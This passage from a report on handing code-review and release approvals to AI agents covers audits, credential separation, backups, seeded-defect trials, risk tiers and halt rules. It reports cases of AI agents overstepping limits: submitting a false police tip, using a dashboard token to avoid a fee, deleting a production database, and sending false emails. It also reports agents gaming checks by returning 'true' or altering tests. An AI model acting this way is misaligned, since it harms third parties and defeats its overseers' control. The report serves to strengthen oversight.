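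5. They grade the work as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands it. Repeated failures cost the unit its authority to release.

The team can appeal, and the result must not affect anyone's performance review. In the invented example, the team lead described the scoring program well and justified its design. The mistake came out only when the auditor asked to see where the program excluded unfinished runs.

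A company could discover a widespread problem with few audits. If a share *f* of its work would fail an audit and auditors pick *n* pieces at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits, so auditors would have to choose the riskiest work instead of sampling at random.

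A proposed trial of 22 audits would take auditors about 1,000 hours, or 45 per audit, and company staff about 150 hours, not counting the time to introduce the auditors to the company's systems. No AI company has tried it yet. A 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues gives the proposal some support, since people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation.

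The audit deliberately leaves some errors to other checks. In a second invented example, an engineer gets a strange test result, reruns the test and reports the second result without finding the cause of the first. The reasoning is flawed, but the engineer can explain what happened, so the team passes with recommendations. An audit could also miss a change that an agent has hidden if the auditors don't ask about that part of the code. Bodkin and colleagues present audits as an early warning to use alongside technical controls on agents.

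Auditor independence is the hardest part to arrange. Auditors who depend on a company for fees or access have a reason to be lenient, and few outside organisations have the necessary expertise. The proposal's strongest remedy is a legal ban on the company choosing its own auditor.

### A false police tip

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, describes cases where Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody had intended. The cases show how long an agent's action can go unnoticed when no person has to approve it, though none of them involved a code review.

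In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page for tips about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude claimed to have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. Claude left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

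This happened on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October according to most reports, or 8 October according to its own. Most of the delay came before Anthropic discovered what had happened. The police did not know about it until Anthropic contacted them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

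The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and said that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families. Anthropic said that Claude appears to have been producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone, and that the cases in its report "had minimal real-world impact". Anthropic had no working check between Claude and the investigators, so the impact in Philadelphia was minimal only because the police website's own handling of tips stopped the false one.

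A human tester would probably have stopped before submitting the form, because most people know not to send sample text to a murder investigation. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. A colleague reviewing the instructions might have noticed the gap, and operations staff might have refused to let the test run on live websites. Neither Bot Mutiny nor Fortune mentions anyone who used to do this work by hand, so the case is better evidence that a check was missing than that Anthropic had removed one.

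In another case, Claude Mythos 5 was working on a researcher's statistics project when it took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the agency's fee. The fee would normally have acted as a check, because a human assistant would have had to ask somebody for the money. The researcher would then have learned about the fee and could have decided what to do. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its report as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did much the same when its credential failed.

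Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. In testing, its new tools blocked every case in the report, but its engineers already knew those cases, so new cases would be a better test.

Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, welcomed the disclosure but told TechCrunch that it showed the need for independent verification, according to Bot Mutiny. One of the four earlier break-ins, in January 2026, supports this view. Anthropic missed it in its first search, which covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, and found the relevant transcripts in August while gathering records to share with METR, an outside evaluation group.

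## How to hand a role to an agent and keep its checks

In 1992, five employees died in fires at the Hickson & Welch chemical plant in Castleford, England, during the cleaning of a vessel containing potentially unstable sludge. After a recent reorganisation, inexperienced team leaders had organised the job, and their area manager was overworked. *Organisational change and major accident hazards*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, cites the fires as a warning that companies often examine changes to people's roles less thoroughly than changes to equipment.

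HSE tells employers to map every task from the old organisation to the new one, measure performance before the change, introduce the change in phases and be ready to reverse it. A software company can follow much the same order when it hands an approval to an agent. HSE says the effort should match the hazard, so a team that hands over spelling corrections needs far less of this than one that hands over migrations.

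### List what the role did

For a DBA, the list of checks can start with records of rejected migrations, review comments and incident reports. These records show what the DBA refused, but not the conversations that led a developer to drop a plan, so interviews can fill the gap. HSE warns that informal knowledge disappears in a reorganisation unless the employer makes a specific effort to capture it. People about to lose a role may exaggerate its importance or hold something back, so someone outside the project should question the list.

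A company can also observe the specialist at work. Stark (2026), in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*, describes how Ona, which sells coding agents, spent two weeks tracking which pull requests human reviewers approved without adding anything else. Observation doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but two weeks is too short to cover yearly events such as the year-end accounts or an annual sale. As a first draft, a company can use the functions of reviewers, DBAs and operations staff described earlier.

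### Mark the functions that prevented harm

For each function, the company should ask what would have happened without it, who else would have stopped the error, and whether anyone could have undone the damage. Suppose the shop's DBA approved 240 migrations last year and changed 18 of them. Twelve of the changes concerned names, five prevented a slow website, and one prevented the loss of every customer's address. The shop should decide which functions it must keep by ranking their worst outcomes, which puts preventing data loss first and naming last, even though naming changes were the most frequent.

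Some protections leave no such record. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that people had approved over half of the pull requests in one of its repositories without a comment. Vercel, which hosts websites and sells a coding agent, concluded that mandatory review was "theater". Its later trial supports this for low-risk changes, but knowing that someone had to approve their code may have made authors more careful, even when reviewers left no comment. HSE recommends working through realistic emergencies to find gaps in protection. The shop could ask who would notice a bad migration at 3 a.m. on the day of a sale, and who would have the power to stop it.

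### Assign each function to a rule, an agent or a person

A fixed rule works best when the company can state a condition exactly and a program can check it, as with a lock timeout. An agent suits work that requires reading code and where the company can undo mistakes, such as looking for missing cases. A named person should keep decisions that depend on unrecorded knowledge, can't be reversed or need someone to be accountable for them.

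The five practitioners interviewed by Stolze and Strässle combined written guidance for the agent, automatic checks on its output, and human oversight, which the researchers call layered supervision. Guidance works only if the agent consults it, but an automatic check examines the code however the agent produced it. One engineer therefore wanted automatic enforcement for every rule that mattered. But he and another participant said that teams can't write down all their assumptions about a system's design in advance.

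A rule can also decide what to do with an agent's findings. *Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) describes this arrangement at the backup company Rewind, where more than a dozen specialised agents look for problems and ordinary, tested code turns their findings into a verdict. An auditor can read the conditions for approval in a file, and changes to authentication or encryption always go to a person. The code makes decisions consistent, but it can't catch a problem that all the agents missed.

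Before assigning the rest to people, the company should add up each person's work, because assignments that are sensible individually can together overload someone, as happened to the area manager. HSE also tells a company that uses contractors to remain an "intelligent customer", with enough expertise of its own to judge the work. The same advice applies to work done by agents.

### Separate the credentials

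No single account should be able to write, approve and release the same change.

| Account | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing agent | Read the code and propose changes | Approve, merge or connect to production |
| Reviewing agent | Read the proposal and return a verdict | Edit the code, the tests or its own instructions |
| Release service | Run the exact version that was approved | Accept new commands from an agent's session |
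| Named person | Approve high-risk changes | Lend the account to an agent |

GitHub builds a similar separation into Agentic Workflows, its system for running agents automatically. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that everything in an automated workflow shares the same level of trust by default, so a misled agent could reach passwords. In Agentic Workflows, the agent can only read and request actions, such as opening a pull request. A separate job with its own permissions carries out each request after the agent has finished. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* says a team can limit each kind of action, but can also configure the system to merge pull requests automatically. So giving the agent and the job separate credentials doesn't guarantee an independent decision.

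At Ona, an agent can approve a low-risk change, but a person always merges it. Rewind also requires a person to merge changes that agents wrote. This keeps a person accountable, but that person can still merge a change without reading it. Ona also treats a switch to another AI model as a material change to its policy, because the old model's record is weak evidence of how the new one will perform.

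### Instructions and permissions

A team can tell an agent in its prompt not to delete data, or it can withhold permission to delete. The instruction takes a minute to write and can express almost anything, including "ask the accounting department first". Withholding permission is cruder and sometimes blocks legitimate work, but it still prevents deletion when the agent misunderstands the task.

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had explicit rules against destructive actions without approval, according to Particle News' *AI agent wipes PocketOS database and backups in 9 seconds*. The founder had created the agent's token only to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the deletion. A team should therefore use a copy of the system to test what a token can do, rather than infer it from the token's purpose.

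*When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes a smaller accident at Google Cloud. Boonstra asked an agent running in a mode that approves actions automatically to create a button. The agent clicked the new button, connected to an old email agent that had no safeguards, and sent false emails to 50 colleagues. Boonstra then added a policy engine, which checks permission before the agent uses any tool, and replaced real names and addresses in templates with placeholders.

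Many teams will want both written rules and software that enforces them. Prisma's *AGENTS.md for databases* includes a rule that an agent must ask before emptying a database, and Prisma's database software enforces a version of that rule. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, describes a newer version of the software that has no reset command. An agent could still delete a table by sending the command directly to the database, so its database account also needs limits.

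### Delayed deletion and backups

With delayed deletion, a request to delete data only schedules the deletion. Abdelwahab describes how a program at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's database, marks the storage volume for deletion and gives the customer 48 hours to cancel.

The delay helps only if someone notices the scheduled deletion before it happens. If an agent schedules a deletion at 6 p.m. on Friday, the 48-hour delay ends on Sunday evening, before most of the shop's staff return. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises pairing a delay with an alert that will arrive even if the company's own systems are compromised. The delay also doesn't protect against overwriting. An agent that sets every customer's language to Polish deletes nothing, so the shop would need an earlier copy of the data to restore the settings.

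That copy has to be out of the agent's reach. NCSC's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* is about criminals who destroy backups before demanding a ransom, but an agent with broad permissions can do the same damage by mistake. One option is for the backup service to refuse all deletion requests from the customer's accounts, including accounts used by programs. Exceptional deletions then need authorisation through a separate channel agreed beforehand.

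NCSC also advises keeping backups for a fixed time rather than keeping a fixed number. If the shop keeps only its seven latest backups, and an agent makes a new one before each of seven failed attempts to repair the customer table, every backup could contain the damage within an hour. NCSC also recommends testing restoration regularly, which would have shown GitLab that its backups were missing before it needed them.

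### Run both arrangements side by side

In a shadow run, the agent judges every change but people still decide. This is slow, but it tests the agent on current work. Vercel spent about three weeks adjusting an agent that labels pull requests as high or low risk, then let engineers see and dispute its reasons. After that, Vercel let low-risk changes skip human review.

Testing the agent on old changes is faster, and their consequences are already known. *AI is approving our pull requests*, from the customer service software company Intercom, describes such a test. The agent objected to a one-line text change, and engineers thought the objection was a mistake until they found that the new text contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code. Every disagreement between the agent and a human reviewer therefore needs an explanation, including when only the human objected.

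High agreement between an agent and human reviewers can be misleading. Rewind required 90% agreement before letting its agent approve changes, and people later agreed with about 99% of the approvals they also reviewed. But if people approve 98% of such changes, an agent that approves everything will reach 98% agreement. Rewind's agent also posted its verdicts during the shadow week, so reviewers could have followed them. It would be better to hide the agent's verdict until the person has decided.

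Even a long shadow run proves little about rare work. At two migrations a week, the shop would see 26 in three months. If the agent judged all of them correctly, the shop could be 95% confident only that the agent's error rate was below about 11%.

### Test the agent with seeded defects

Seeded defects provide more evidence in less time. If an agent misses a share *p* of defects, its chance of finding all *n* seeded ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent that misses 5% has a 4.6% chance of finding all of 60 seeded defects, so finding all 60 supports a miss rate below about 5% at 95% confidence. To support a rate below 1%, the agent has to find about 300 without a miss.

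| Defects found | Miss rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | Below about 26% |
| 60 of 60 | Below about 5% |
| 59 of 60 | Below about 8% |
| 57 of 60 | Below about 12% |
| 300 of 300 | Below about 1% |

If the 60 defects consist of ten each of six kinds, a perfect score supports only the 26% limit on the miss rate for any one kind. The shop should therefore choose most of its defects from the kinds it fears most. The defects should also differ from each other, since an agent that finds one missing lock timeout will probably find the next 59. The trial also needs changes without defects, to measure false alarms. People should review the same set for comparison, and someone must remove every planted defect before release.

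These limits apply to real errors only if the planted errors are equally hard to find, and planted errors are often easier. A developer who plants an error usually changes a line or two of working code, while an agent that misunderstands a requirement may write code, tests and a description that are all consistent with each other. Suppose the reviewing agent misses 2% of easy errors and 30% of hard ones. If 90% of the planted errors but only half of the real ones are easy, it will miss about 5% of the planted errors and 16% of the real ones.

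The shop can narrow this gap by recreating errors from its own past incidents and asking the DBA to design others, but it can't plant an error that nobody has thought of. Osmani points out that models rarely object when a requirement was never written down, and the people who design a trial are likely to overlook the same requirement. A person should therefore keep rereading a random sample of the changes the agent approves.

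### Widen by risk level

Requiring human approval for every change is simple, and it prevents dangerous changes from skipping review because they were mislabelled as safe. It makes sense for a team that has few changes and whose reviewers have been shown to find errors. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) argues that at high volume, it limits the agents' output to what people can read. Requiring approval based on risk lets reviewers focus on dangerous changes, but it depends on recognising which changes are dangerous.

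After Vercel stopped requiring human approval for low-risk changes, large high-risk ones got their first review in 9.0 hours instead of 24.7, and reviewers raised security concerns in 27.2% of high-risk reviews, up from 6.3%. The new risk labels may have prompted some of those concerns. But the classifier labels only 93% of changes affecting data integrity as high risk. If the shop made 200 such changes a year, about 14 would get no human review. A fixed rule that sends every migration file to a person would catch any of those that contain a migration, so fixed rules should run before the classifier.

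Companies disagree about whether the size of a code change should count in its review. Ona's agent can't approve a change of 1,000 lines or more, and Intercom's rejects large changes too. Rewind grades risk by content, because a twelve-line migration can lock a table of 50 million rows, while thousands of generated lines may be harmless. Size is a reasonable measure of how hard a change is to review, but a poor measure of how much harm it could do.

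Vercel treats changes to tests as low risk, while Meta excludes some automated changes to tests from automatic approval. Osmani advises reading test changes more carefully than other code, because an agent may alter a test to fit its own mistake. Meta's approach is safer, at least when a change removes or weakens a test.

| Risk level | Example at the shop | Check before release | Protection afterwards |
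|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A correction to a help page | An agent and the automatic tests | Quick reversal |
| Medium | New email code behind a feature flag | An agent and a specification confirmed by a person | Staged rollout and an engineer on watch |
| High | A migration of the customer table | Fixed rules and the table's owner | Backup and a rehearsed repair |
| Irreversible | Deleting a column | Two named people | Delayed deletion and a tested backup |

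The last two columns offer different kinds of protection. A staged rollout can catch faults that no approver foresaw, so it suits the email code. Deleting a database column needs approval beforehand because the team can't reverse it. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies published joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* reports that the agencies recommend starting with lower-risk tasks. They also put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", in a passage quoted by TinyFish.

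An agent should earn each higher level. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves some changes without a person. Many of these changes come from an agent that follows prewritten instructions for one type of task. Each set of instructions needs a 60-day record with no production incidents, few reverts, few human rejections and enough merged changes to judge. By default, only the 20% of changes that a statistical model scores as safest qualify, but a good record can raise this to 50%. Another AI system then has to classify everything in the change as safe. Approved changes wait before they merge so a person can still object.

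Meta also sets a daily limit, from 10 to 2,000, on how many changes each set of instructions can merge. If nobody notices an error for three days, a limit of 10 allows 30 bad changes and a limit of 2,000 allows 6,000.

### Decide in advance when to go back

Before the trial, Vercel decided it would stop if reverts exceeded 5.1%, three times their usual rate, if rollbacks tripled, or if engineers turned against the system. But the usual rate of 1.7% covered all changes, and Vercel was handing over only low-risk ones. When people still reviewed those changes, Vercel reverted only 0.39% of them, so the 5.1% limit was 13 times their normal rate. Each risk level needs its own limit, based on the revert rate for changes at that level.

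A limit also has to allow for chance. Suppose the shop merges 100 low-risk changes a week and normally reverts one. Even if nothing has changed, it will see four or more reverts in about one week a year. If the true rate triples, the shop will take about three weeks on average to hit a limit of four reverts a week. It can accept that delay for help pages, but for deletions it should stop after a single failure.

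| Measure | Reading that calls for a halt |
|---|---|
| Irreversible harm from a change an agent approved | One case |
| High-risk changes merged without their named approver | One case, until the team closes the gap |
| An agent acting outside its permissions | One success, or repeated attempts |
| Test restoration of a backup | One failure halts every migration that alters or deletes existing data |
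| Seeded defects | One missed defect that would destroy data, or clearly more misses than in the first trial |
| Reverts and urgent repairs at one risk level | More than chance would explain |
| Random sample of approved changes | A person finds a serious error |
| Human review of high-risk changes | Reviewers have too little time or can't explain what they approved |

Someone should be responsible for the number of unreviewed merges, because it can rise without anyone deciding to let it. Osmani cites Faros data in which it rose 31.3% after teams adopted AI. Rewind also reviews reverts, incidents and human overrides every quarter. If it tells its agent to ignore a kind of finding, the exception expires after 90 days unless someone justifies it again.

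After a halt, the affected changes should go back to people automatically, and a person should decide when to resume. This works only if those people still have the access, time and skill to do the job. HSE notes that harm from a reorganisation can appear six months to a year later, so a company that dismisses its DBA after a good first month may have nobody to take the work back.

### Arrangements that companies have published

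Meta's system, RADAR, is the largest, having reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Adams and colleagues report that its changes were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. Much of this difference would exist whoever reviewed the changes, because Meta chose them for their low risk. In the researchers' example of the risk score, the riskiest 10% of changes include 60% of the changes that cause incidents, so a change in that group is 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as a change outside it. The results show that Meta can pick out safe changes, but they don't show what human reviewers would have caught in them.

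Vercel provides a better comparison. It reverted none of 671 low-risk changes that skipped human review and two of 513 that received it. Vercel calculates that the true revert rate for the unreviewed changes is probably below 0.6%. However, engineers could still request a review, so the two groups may have differed. The revert rate also leaves out faults that nobody noticed. Only one rollback involved an incident, and it followed a change that the classifier had labelled high risk and a person had approved.

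At Intercom, AI approves more than 19% of pull requests without a human reviewer. None of the 100 or so changes in its pilot needed reverting, which suggests a revert rate below about 3%. Intercom also reports reverting 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of human-written ones, but these figures compare who wrote the code, so they don't measure how well AI reviews it. The comparison may also be skewed because agents drive 93% of Intercom's pull requests, and the few that people still write may be unusually difficult.

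Boonstra's team at Google Cloud gives conditional approvals, in which a reviewer approves a change provided it passes its tests. This avoids 12-hour waits between time zones. A program can enforce this condition, unlike the conditions in Manji's team, where two changes merged without the fixes reviewers had asked for. But the reviewer must still judge everything the tests don't cover before approving.

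StrongDM, which sells software that controls access to companies' systems, has gone furthest. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) sets out its AI team's rules, which bar people from writing or reviewing code. Early on, agents passed narrow tests with code that just returned "true". The team now writes scenarios describing how customers would use the software, and often stores them outside the codebase, where the coding agents can't rewrite them. Agents run thousands of these scenarios an hour against copies of services such as Slack, and a language model judges what share of the runs would satisfy the user.

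At StrongDM, people still decide what the software should do, so the human check now comes before coding. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the agents that build the software may share blind spots with the agents that judge it. An average satisfaction rate also hides how serious the failures are. A rate of 99% could mean that 1% of users see a misplaced button or that 1% lose their data.

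| Arrangement | Published results | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Meta: automatic approval of low-risk changes | A third of the reverts and a fiftieth of the incidents per change | Other changes were riskier to begin with |
| Vercel: human review only for high-risk changes | No reverts in 671 changes | Engineers chose which changes to have reviewed |
| Intercom: specialised reviewing agents | No reverts in the pilot of about 100 | No comparable group reviewed by people |
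| Rewind: agents' findings, fixed verdict | No reverts or incidents linked to its approvals | One week of live use |
| Ona: agent approves, person merges | Median wait for approval down from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes | No failure rates |
| Google Cloud: conditional approval | One team's experience | No failure rates |
| StrongDM: no human code review | A description of the method | No defect or incident rates |
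| Stolze and Strässle: layered supervision | Practices of five people | No measured outcomes |

One of the five participants in Stolze and Strässle's study also co-wrote it. Another described a project in which AI-generated changes accumulated for months without enough review, until the team had to discard a feature and rebuild it. He thought the team might have noticed the problem earlier if it had written less code.

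### The order emails again

Suppose the shop uses this procedure to add its column for the customer's preferred language. It could assign the old approvers' functions to the following rules, agents and people.

| Function | Who or what takes it over |
|---|---|
| Asking whether the shop needs the column | The product manager, after an agent has searched every system, including billing, for an existing one |
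| Remembering the accounting export | A list of everything that reads the customer table, kept by the table's owner |
| Preventing a lock queue | A rule that requires a short timeout and retries |
| Noticing customers without a stated language | A specification that the product manager confirms |
| Avoiding the sale | A release calendar that blocks the date |
| Watching the result | An engineer on call who accepted the release beforehand |

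In this case, the search shows that billing already stores a language for every customer. The product manager can cancel the column, so the shop avoids the migration.

If the billing language turns out to be unsuitable, perhaps because it records the language of a company's invoices, the work continues. The writing agent proposes the migration and the email code as one request, so that it can't separate the low-risk part from its context. The owner of the customer table checks the list, tells the accounting department and approves the exact migration, which the release service then runs. An agent reviews the email code, which merges with its feature flag off. Turning on the flag is a separate release that needs its own approval.

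The shop then turns on the flag for 1% of customers. If it sends 5,000 order emails a day and one in 25 goes to a Polish speaker, only about two Polish emails a day will test the new code. The shop should therefore choose a first group with enough customers in each language, or wait longer before turning on the flag for more customers. An automatic rule turns the flag off if the number of emails drops sharply or any customer gets a language other than the one they chose. The column stays in place, so reversing the release doesn't erase anyone's preference.
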